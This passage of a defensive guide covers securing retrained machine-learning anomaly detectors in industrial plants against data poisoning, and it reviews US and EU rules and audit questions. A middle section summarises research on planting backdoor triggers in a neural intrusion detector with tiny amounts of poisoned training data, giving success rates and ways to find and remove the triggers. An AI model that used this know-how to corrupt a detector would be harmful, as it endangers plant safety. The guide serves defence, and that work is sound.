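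A second rule prevents this by barring any model whose blind band is more than 3% wider than the reference model's. The limit then stays at 30.9 centimetres, however many releases follow. This limit holds only for the signals and kinds of falsification that the plant measures, so the test program should repeat the measurement for the flow meters and for readings that drift instead of freezing.

Some variation between models is harmless and comes from the random weights with which neural networks start training. In the tests by Ozbek and colleagues, the clean F1 of most detectors varied by less than 0.01 from one random seed to another. The example plant should train several models on identical data before choosing its limits. If the blind bands of those models already differ by 4%, a 3% rule would reject good models.

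As the reference model ages, it will gradually raise more false alarms on live readings, but it remains useful in the gate because the stored recordings don't change. After a permanent change to the plant, such as a larger pump, those recordings no longer describe it. The staff then record a new baseline and train a new reference with as much care as at commissioning. They should keep the old reference. Routinely renewing the reference every year would bring back the problem it is meant to solve.

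### Looking for hidden triggers

A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is a pattern planted during training that later makes the model accept an attack that contains it. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal it because they don't contain the pattern.

In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) planted triggers in a neural network that sorts network connections into normal traffic and several kinds of attack. They report that altering 0.001% of the training data (one record in 100,000) is enough to plant them. Accuracy on unaltered data stayed at about 97%.

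In one set of results for password-guessing attacks, 28% of the attacks with the trigger passed as normal when 0.001% of the data were altered, 79% at 0.002% and all of them at 0.005%. Triggers based on packet timing generally needed fewer altered records than those based on packet rates.

To find a trigger, Spelter and colleagues change one property of the attack records at a time, such as connection duration, and look for the smallest change that makes most attacks pass as normal. This search isn't reliable on its own, because even a clean model is sensitive to some properties. In one poisoned model, the property that carried the trigger ranked only 21st.

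They therefore use a small set of trusted data to train a second model, with the same design as the first, to imitate the first model's normal behaviour (distillation). They run the search on both models and rank the properties by how much the results differ. The right property, which had ranked 21st, now came first. It also came first in another case. In a third it came a close second, so an analyst would have had to inspect the top two properties.

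The figure of 0.001% comes from a supervised classifier trained on labelled attacks in office-network data, so it can't be applied to a plant. A detector that learns only from a plant's normal readings has no attack labels to corrupt, and Kravchik and colleagues needed whole cycles of false readings to poison their autoencoders. The search also changes only one property at a time, so it can miss triggers that combine two properties, which were often more effective.

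The example plant can still usefully compare the new model with the reference model by replaying its recorded attacks through both, varying one signal at a time, and measuring how large a change silences each alarm. If a 1% change in the outflow silences the new model but silencing the reference model takes 10%, the release should wait until the engineer knows why. Testing pairs of signals as well is practical with four signals but takes far more computation with 50.

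### The parallel run and the approval

CISA recommends testing AI systems away from production first, starting with simple simulations and moving on to realistic equipment. The example plant can run the new model on a spare computer, then connect that computer to a spare PLC. The model receives live readings only after these tests.

In the parallel run, the old model continues to raise the alarms while the new one only records the alarms it would have raised. The reference model runs alongside them. The run lasts thirty days, which covers more than 200 cycles of the tank and ideally a cleaning and a maintenance job. Whenever the models disagree, the engineer has to find a physical explanation. Missing alarms from the new model deserve more attention than extra ones, because a poisoned model fails to raise alarms when it should.

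| Stage of the gate | Rule in the example plant |
|---|---|
| Normal operation | No more false alarms than the current model on verified readings that neither has trained on |
| Secret tests | An alarm in all 60 cases, each before its deadline |
| Blind band, for each signal | At most 2% wider than the current model's and 3% wider than the reference model's |
| Trigger search | No signal that silences the new model much more easily than the reference model |
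| Parallel run | Thirty days, with every disagreement explained |
| Approval | The engineer proposes the release, and the quality manager approves and signs it |

The approval should name both people and state why the plant needs the new model, which data it was trained on and how it scored. "Scheduled update" is a weak reason. PETRAS also asks for every model update to be documented, and these records help identify which version went wrong.

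If the current model has become nearly useless, a month's delay leaves the plant poorly protected. In that case, the plant can let either model raise the alarm during the parallel run. Operators will get more false alarms for a few weeks, but the plant keeps the old model's detections while it checks the new one.

### Testing the detector in use

A model that passed its tests in January may fail them in June, for example because an update changed the preprocessing script. The plant therefore needs to test the model with anomalies regularly.

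Once a week, at a time the operators don't know, a program in the detector zone copies the live readings and freezes the level reading in the copy. A second instance of the model receives the copy while the first continues to monitor the plant, so the test can't mask a real attack. Every three months, during maintenance, the engineer connects a signal generator in place of the level sensor. This tests the whole route from the sensor cable to the alarm screen, and whether the operator responds.

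Falsified readings used to test the detector must stay out of the training data. The usual filter removes only readings that raised an alarm, so it keeps any test readings that the detector missed. If nobody marks the tests in the event log, the next model will learn to accept the falsifications that the current one misses.

CISA also recommends regular assessments by people who attack the system as an adversary would. A small plant could hire a tester once a year and ask for one attack that isn't in the secret set. If the detector misses the attack, the quality manager adds it to the set.

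### Signs of poisoning

None of the signs below proves an attack, since each has a common harmless cause.

| Sign | Common harmless cause | How to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| The blind band for one signal widens over several models | A noisier sensor | Retrain on older verified data and test the sensor by hand |
| The reference model keeps raising alarms about one signal and the current model doesn't | Wear, or a new operating range | Look for a physical cause and check the balance of level and flows |
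| Residuals for one signal gather just below the threshold | A threshold close to the normal variation | Check when it began and whether other signals changed too |
| Test anomalies take longer to raise an alarm | A longer detection window or a slow server | Run the same test on the saved copy of the detector |
| A new model raises alarms as soon as someone replaces a sensor | A badly calibrated replacement | Test both sensors against a separate gauge |

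Either drift or poisoning can produce the second sign. The 2015 model in *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* repeatedly raised alarms about the same few sensors when run on the 2017 data. The paper attributes this to drift, which is reasonable, but a corrupted sensor could produce the same pattern, and only checking the instrument would show which was the cause.

A cluster of residuals just below the threshold is a more specific sign of poisoning. The simpler of the two poisoning methods that Kravchik and colleagues tested takes the largest step that doesn't raise an alarm, so its false readings should produce such a cluster. Their other method takes smaller steps, so a plant can't conclude much if there is no cluster.

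### Stopping, reverting and rebuilding

When staff suspect poisoning, they should first stop all retraining and lock learning mode, which does almost no harm if they are wrong. The detector should stay on, because a model that misses one kind of attack can still detect others. Staff should also save copies of the current model, its settings and the logs before changing anything else.

The next action is to make sure the plant is safe without the detector. CISA advises that a plant's incident and safety procedures include ways to bypass or replace an AI system. The example plant has three fixed rules that are not learned from data. They raise an alarm if the level leaves the range from 0.8 to 2.2 metres, if it stays still for 15 minutes with the pump off, or if it differs from the level implied by the flows by more than 5 centimetres over an hour. The second rule would reveal the overflow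 attack about an hour and three quarters before the overflow. A careful attacker could avoid triggering any of the rules, so someone also reads the dipstick on every shift and tests the float switch that starts the pump at 2.5 metres.

Then the plant reverts to an older model, ideally the newest one whose training data all come from before the last check the suspect sensor passed. The previous version may have learned from the same false readings. If nobody can identify a suitable model, the plant has to use the reference model, which produces more false alarms. The staff should accept those for a few weeks instead of raising the threshold.

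Reverting doesn't repair the sensor, so technicians should replace it and keep the old one for examination.

To date the contamination, the engineer measures the blind band of every saved model. The first model whose band is too wide must have been trained on some of the false readings, so the contamination began no later than the end of its training data. The engineer then replays the archive through the reference model. Because ordinary wear can also increase the residuals, the engineer compares the result with the balance of level and flows. The sensor's calibration dates in the provenance records may narrow the period further. If a range of dates remains, the plant should reject everything from the earliest date onward.

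Finally, the plant trains a new model from the baseline and the data that are still trusted, and puts it through the whole gate. Spelter and colleagues tested a shortcut for when the original data are unavailable. They removed the neurons that responded most strongly to the trigger, then trained the network briefly on clean data. In four of five cases, only 1% to 3% of the triggered attacks still passed as normal, but in the fifth, 26% did. A plant with a verified archive has little reason to accept that uncertainty, particularly as retraining a small autoencoder takes little computing.

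### A worked incident, from September to March

In this invented incident, the example plant's level sensor gives false readings on most nights for nearly five months. The error never exceeds 12 centimetres and is gone by midnight, so the daily balance and daytime dipstick readings look normal. Model 14 has a blind band of 30.0 centimetres, the same as the reference model.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
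| 6 September | A contractor replaces the level sensor. |
| 14 September | The false evening readings begin. No alarm sounds. |
| 1 December | September's readings have completed their 60 days in quarantine. The engineer and the quality manager approve them. |
| 2 December | The plant trains Model 15 because the pump has worn. Its blind band is 30.5 centimetres, which is within both limits. The parallel run begins. |
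| 4 January | Model 15 goes into use. |
| 2 February, morning | The plant trains Model 16 with readings up to the end of November. Its blind band is 31.1 centimetres, 2.0% wider than Model 15's but 3.7% wider than the reference model's. The gate rejects it. |
| 2 February, afternoon | The engineer stops retraining, switches on the fixed rules and reverts to Model 14, which learned only from readings taken before the sensor was changed. |
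| 3 February | Replaying the archive through the reference model reveals larger residuals on most evenings since 14 September. An hourly balance confirms them. |
| 4 February | Technicians fit a sensor from another manufacturer and check it with a dipstick at several levels. They also replace the pump's worn impeller. |
| 5 February | The plant marks all level readings from 6 September to 4 February as unfit for training. |
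| 8 February | The plant trains Model 17 on the baseline and verified readings up to 5 September. Its blind band is 30.1 centimetres, and its parallel run begins. |
| 11 March | Model 17 goes into use. |

Model 16 was just inside the 2% limit for a single release, so it would have passed if it had been compared only with Model 15. The engineer rejects the readings from 6 September onward, rather than from 14 September, because nobody can vouch for the sensor during its first eight days.

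On 2 February, the staff can't yet tell whether they are dealing with an attacker or a faulty sensor, but they can act without knowing because the recovery steps are the same. If the examination finds altered software in the sensor, the plant then has to inspect everything else the contractor touched, including the PLC.

Because the impeller was replaced, the pump again behaves as it did in the older data. Without that repair, Models 14 and 17 would both have raised false alarms, and the plant would have had to wait for new readings to pass through quarantine.

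The daily balance missed the false readings because the error had disappeared by the end of each calculation. Over an hour, errors of 0.5% in both flow meters could explain a gap of less than 1 centimetre, so an hourly balance in September would have exposed a reported level that slipped by several centimetres in that time. The plant now runs the hourly balance permanently and takes some of its dipstick readings in the evening.

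## What official guidance and rules ask for, and how to audit an installation

An auditor can hold a plant to the law, its contracts and its own written procedures. Official guidance is not binding by itself, but a plant can make it binding by writing it into a contract or procedure. This matters for machine-learning detectors because most government publications on data poisoning are guidance, and the binding rules cover few industrial detectors.

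### Guidance on AI in industrial plants

CISA and eight partner agencies published the most closely related official guidance in December 2025. It covers AI in operational technology (the agencies' term for industrial control equipment) and is voluntary.

The agencies are most specific about connections. They want plants to push data out to an AI system. If the data continue to the business network, they want one-way transfers through a staging area that the plant audits. For vendors, they suggest contracts that state which AI features a product contains, and a data policy that can stop the vendor from training its own models on the plant's readings.

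Under the official guidance, humans remain responsible for safety, and plants need a way to bypass the AI system. The guidance also advises logging the AI system's decisions under an identity that no person or other machine uses. An auditor can then tell whether the retraining program or an engineer made a change.

Operators should also know how many false alarms to expect for each real event. Suppose the example plant's detector raises one false alarm a month, and a real attack occurs once in ten years. Even if the detector catches the attack, 120 of the 121 alarms in those ten years are false. The auditor should therefore ask what operators do with an ordinary alarm, since they will probably treat one caused by a real attack the same way.

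Poisoning gets much less attention. The agencies mention it twice, first as one of the threats to plant data and later as an attack to include in threat models. In the next sentence, they advise continuing to refine models with new data, without explaining how to check the data first. They give no advice on quarantining new data or comparing a retrained model with an older one. The NSA (2025) summary of the guidance lists six key measures, none of which is specifically about protecting training data.

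The guidance covers every use of AI in a plant, from maintenance forecasts to chatbots, which may be why it gives little detail. The agencies warn that current international AI standards mostly suit office systems. They point to a few standards from the European standards body ETSI, including one on the security of the data supply chain.

### Guidance on training data

For training data, NSA's May 2025 AI data security sheet is more useful to an auditor. It is also voluntary, and CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) only encourages operators of critical infrastructure to review it.

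NSA's most useful guidance concerns retraining. NSA says that a model needs to be verified again each time new data enter it, and that operators should protect those data as strictly as the original training set. A plant that secures its commissioning data but retrains every month from an unprotected historian would not meet this standard.

Other parts of the guidance fit a plant less well. Much of the advice on poisoning is about datasets collected from the web, where an attacker can buy expired web addresses and replace their content. NSA says this can cost as little as $60 for one dataset. NSA also recommends removing near-duplicate records, but a tank that fills and empties seven times a day produces near-duplicates in normal operation.

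NSA suggests combining several models that reach a consensus, so that a poisoned minority is outvoted. But if three detectors decide on each alarm by majority vote, an attacker has to silence only two of them. Letting any one detector raise the alarm, as in the test with two autoencoders, is harder to defeat because the attacker has to silence them all.

### Guidance on accounts, changes and recovery

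CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with the FBI and three US government departments, describes how to run a plant as if an intruder were already inside. The agencies wrote it mainly for government facilities, but any plant can use it.

The agencies advise against connecting the office network's account system to the control network's, and recommend sending logs out of the control network over a one-way connection. Every configuration change should go through engineering, safety and operational reviews, with a full backup immediately before and after it. The agencies don't apply this process to changes in detection thresholds or muted alarms, but a plant can do so in its own procedures, and an auditor can then check whether staff follow them.

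The guide calls detectors that learn a baseline highly effective in plants, provided that "carefully defined learning windows" capture every mode of operation. It doesn't explain how to make sure that no intruder is active during the window, which is surprising because it starts by assuming a breach. It also describes detectors for which engineers define the valid behaviour themselves. These have no training data to poison, although false sensor readings can still mislead them.

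The agencies recommend reviewing incident plans at least quarterly and testing them at least once a year. The plan should specify who may disconnect a system and when they should do it. For a learned detector, the plant could also specify who may stop retraining and who may restore an older model.

NIST's guide to OT security, which is voluntary for private plants, is the better reference for network separation, remote access and backups. It is mainly about protecting control systems, so it isn't enough to judge whether a plant has checked its training data properly.

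IEC 62443 is a series of international standards for the security of industrial control systems. It becomes binding when a contract or a regulator requires it. The plant's owner divides the plant into zones and sets a target security level for each, from 1 (protects against casual or accidental misuse) to 4 (protects against skilled attackers with extensive resources). An auditor can check that the target for the detector's zone is at least as high as the target for the zone it monitors. But the levels rate technical protections such as access control, so a plant could meet level 4 everywhere and still train its detector on falsified sensor readings.

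### The North American grid rule

The main binding rule on monitoring inside industrial networks covers the North American power grid. NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes mandatory standards for the grid, and FERC, the US energy regulator, approves them.

NERC's *CIP-015-1* requires grid companies to collect network traffic inside their security perimeters, detect anomalous activity and evaluate it. They must keep the data about each anomaly until they have finished dealing with it, and protect all the data they collect against unauthorised deletion or modification.

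The standard covers control systems that could have a high impact on the grid, and medium-impact ones with "external routable connectivity". FERC's order approving the standard, *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025), defines this as access from outside the perimeter over a two-way network connection. A medium-impact site whose only outside link is a data diode would probably be exempt. Companies with only low-impact systems are also exempt, but FERC (2026) approved stronger protections for those systems in a separate standard, CIP-003-11. The example plant supplies water, so none of these rules apply to it.

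No company has to comply with CIP-015 yet. NERC's board adopted a second version on 17 June 2026, according to the *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard* (2026) from IESO, Ontario's grid operator. Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2* (2026) reports that FERC approved it on 10 August and gives the full timetable. Its start dates for each version match those listed by Texas RE, which oversees compliance in Texas.

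| Date | What becomes enforceable |
|---|---|
| 1 October 2028 | CIP-015-1, for high-impact and connected medium-impact systems at control centres |
| 1 October 2029 | CIP-015-2 replaces it and adds the systems that manage electronic and physical access at control centres |
| 1 October 2030 | The remaining connected medium-impact systems, and related equipment such as engineering workstations |
| 1 October 2031 | The access systems at those remaining sites |

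Many companies need better network monitoring before then. Dragos found it adequate in only 46% of the industrial environments it assessed, though Dragos sells such monitoring and its customers aren't a random sample.

CIP-015 helps against poisoning mostly as a side effect. FERC wanted data protected so that an attacker couldn't remove evidence, and the same protection makes it harder to alter stored traffic before a detector learns from it. But companies don't have to keep traffic that isn't relevant to an anomaly, and a company that discards it may have no clean data for rebuilding a poisoned model.

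According to NERC's *Technical Rationale Project 2025-02 Internal Network Security Monitoring Standard Revision* (2025), a non-binding explanation of the standard, companies don't have to monitor 4–20 mA circuits, the wires that carry readings from many sensors. A detector can therefore comply without receiving any evidence that a sensor's readings are false. The document accepts machine-learning detectors as a way to comply. It also doesn't treat muting some or all alerts during maintenance as a violation, and the standard doesn't require an expiry date for the mute.

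Each company also uses its existing procedures to classify the monitoring system itself, and may conclude that only the rules for protecting sensitive information apply to it. NERC accepts the detector's configuration settings or its learned baseline as evidence of compliance. This evidence shows that a baseline exists, but the detector may have learned an intruder's traffic as part of it.

### The poisoning clause in the EU AI Act

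Article 15 of the EU AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems to have measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate their training data, which the Act calls data poisoning. High-risk systems include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

A detector that a plant uses only for cybersecurity probably falls outside these duties. Under Recital 55 of the Act, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. Recitals help courts interpret a law but aren't binding.

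The exemption also depends on how the plant uses the detector. The same recital gives systems for monitoring water pressure as an example of a safety component. The exemption would be much harder to claim if the example plant let its detector stop the pump or relied on it to warn of dangerous equipment faults.

Most of the duties fall on the system's provider, usually the vendor, but a plant that builds its own high-risk system becomes the provider. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. The auditor should check which date is in force.

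The table compares what the guidance advises with what CIP-015 and the AI Act require. Other laws and contracts may add duties.

| Safeguard | Where it is advised | Required by CIP-015 or the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data out of the plant one way | CISA's AI guidance and CISA's zero trust guide | No |
| Protecting collected network data from changes | NSA's data sheet | Yes, by CIP-015 from October 2028 |
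| Recording where training data came from | NSA's data sheet | By the AI Act, for high-risk systems |
| Defending against poisoning | NSA's data sheet, and briefly in CISA's AI guidance | By the AI Act, for high-risk systems |
| Reviewing every configuration change | CISA's zero trust guide | Not by CIP-015 |
| Human oversight | CISA's AI guidance | By the AI Act, for high-risk systems |

### Twelve audit questions

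Few of these safeguards are legally required, so the auditor and the plant should agree on the questions beforehand. The auditor, rather than the plant, should choose which dates and records to inspect, starting with the model running on the day of the audit and tracing it back to the sensors. For stored monitoring data, Texas RE suggests considering who has access rights, whether the backups are secure and how the company maintains data integrity.

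| Question | Evidence | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Can anyone in the monitored zone connect to the detector? | A connection attempt from the engineering workstation while the auditor watches | The detector answers, or staff can offer only a network diagram |
| 2. Who can change the detector? | Account lists from the detector, its server and its backup system | A shared account, or a password that also works in the monitored zone |
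| 3. Do the current settings match the approved ones? | A fresh export of the threshold, window, signal list and muted alarms | A difference nobody can explain, or a mute with no end date |
| 4. When did the detector last learn? | The learning log for the past year, with the request for each period | Learning that started without a request |
| 5. Is the running model the approved one? | A hash that the auditor recalculates, and a damaged copy for a spare detector to load | The hashes differ, or the spare detector accepts the damaged copy |
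| 6. Where did its training data come from? | Provenance records for days that the auditor picks | Missing days, or data that exist only in the historian |
| 7. Why did staff accept those data as normal? | Signed approvals, maintenance orders and calibration results for the same days | "It raised no alarm" is the only reason |
| 8. Does an independent measurement agree with the sensors? | A dipstick reading during the audit, and earlier ones | The last check is older than the newest training data |
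| 9. How did the model compare with the trusted reference model? | The release report, including the attacks that the model missed | Staff compared it only with the previous version |
| 10. Does an alarm reach someone who acts on it? | An unannounced test with a falsified reading in a copy of the data | No response, or test readings that later turn up in the training data |
| 11. Can the plant restore an older model? | A timed restoration on a spare computer | The backup lacks the settings or the preprocessing script |
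| 12. What can the vendor change? | The contract, the update settings and the log of the last remote session | Automatic updates, or a login that is always open |

The formula for the number of release tests also gives the number of days to inspect for questions 6 and 7. If one day in ten has a faulty record, 29 randomly chosen days have a 95% chance of including at least one such day. If only one day in a hundred has a faulty record, the same chance requires about 300 days, so a script should check that every day has a complete record. The auditor can then use the time to judge whether the explanations make sense.

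The answers also differ in urgency. If the plant fails any of the first five questions, someone may be able to silence the detector within minutes, so staff should fix those faults first. If it fails question 6, 7 or 8, nobody can rule out false training data, so the plant should stop retraining and revert, as it would for suspected poisoning, until it has checked the records. If it fails question 10 because no operator responded, improving the model won't fix the problem.

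The auditor should also confirm that the plant stays safe when the detector is wrong. In the example plant, the auditor would watch someone test the float switch and ask an operator to explain how to run the pump by hand.

### A minimum set for a small utility

A utility with three or four employees can't run the whole programme. CISA and its partners advise plants to consider whether an established technology meets their needs before they adopt AI. For one tank and one pump, it may be enough to set fixed limits and compare the level with the flows. A learned detector makes more sense when the plant has too many signals for staff to write rules for each one.

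If the utility does use a machine-learning detector, it can save the most effort by freezing the model, which removes most of the work of verifying data and testing new releases. Someone must still check the detector's starting baseline by hand.

The times below are rough estimates for a plant like the example, after the initial installation.

| Task | How often | Time per month |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the PLC isn't reachable from the internet, that no default passwords remain and that the integrator's login is off | Monthly | 30 minutes |
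| Check that the detector still has its own computer and passwords, and that its one-way feed works | Monthly | 15 minutes |
| Compare the settings and the model's hash with a printed copy, and confirm that learning is off | Weekly | 20 minutes |
| Compare the level sensor with a dipstick, at varying times of day | Daily | 2.5 hours |
| Write down repairs, faults and manual operation | As they happen | 30 minutes |
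| Test the alarm with a false reading, and test the float switch | Monthly | 1 hour |

This takes about five hours a month, half of it for dipstick readings, some of which a separate pressure sensor could replace. The utility also needs an offline copy of the detector, its model and its settings that staff update only after an approved change.

The utility can leave out trigger searches, noise fingerprints and a second detector. It can also do without signing software if someone compares the hashes with the printed copy, although a change could then go unnoticed for up to a week.

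The plant will eventually change enough to need a new model. The utility could hire help just to build it and ask a neighbouring utility to give the second approval. If it can't arrange either, and the old model raises false alarms most days, staff should switch to fixed rules instead of turning on automatic learning.
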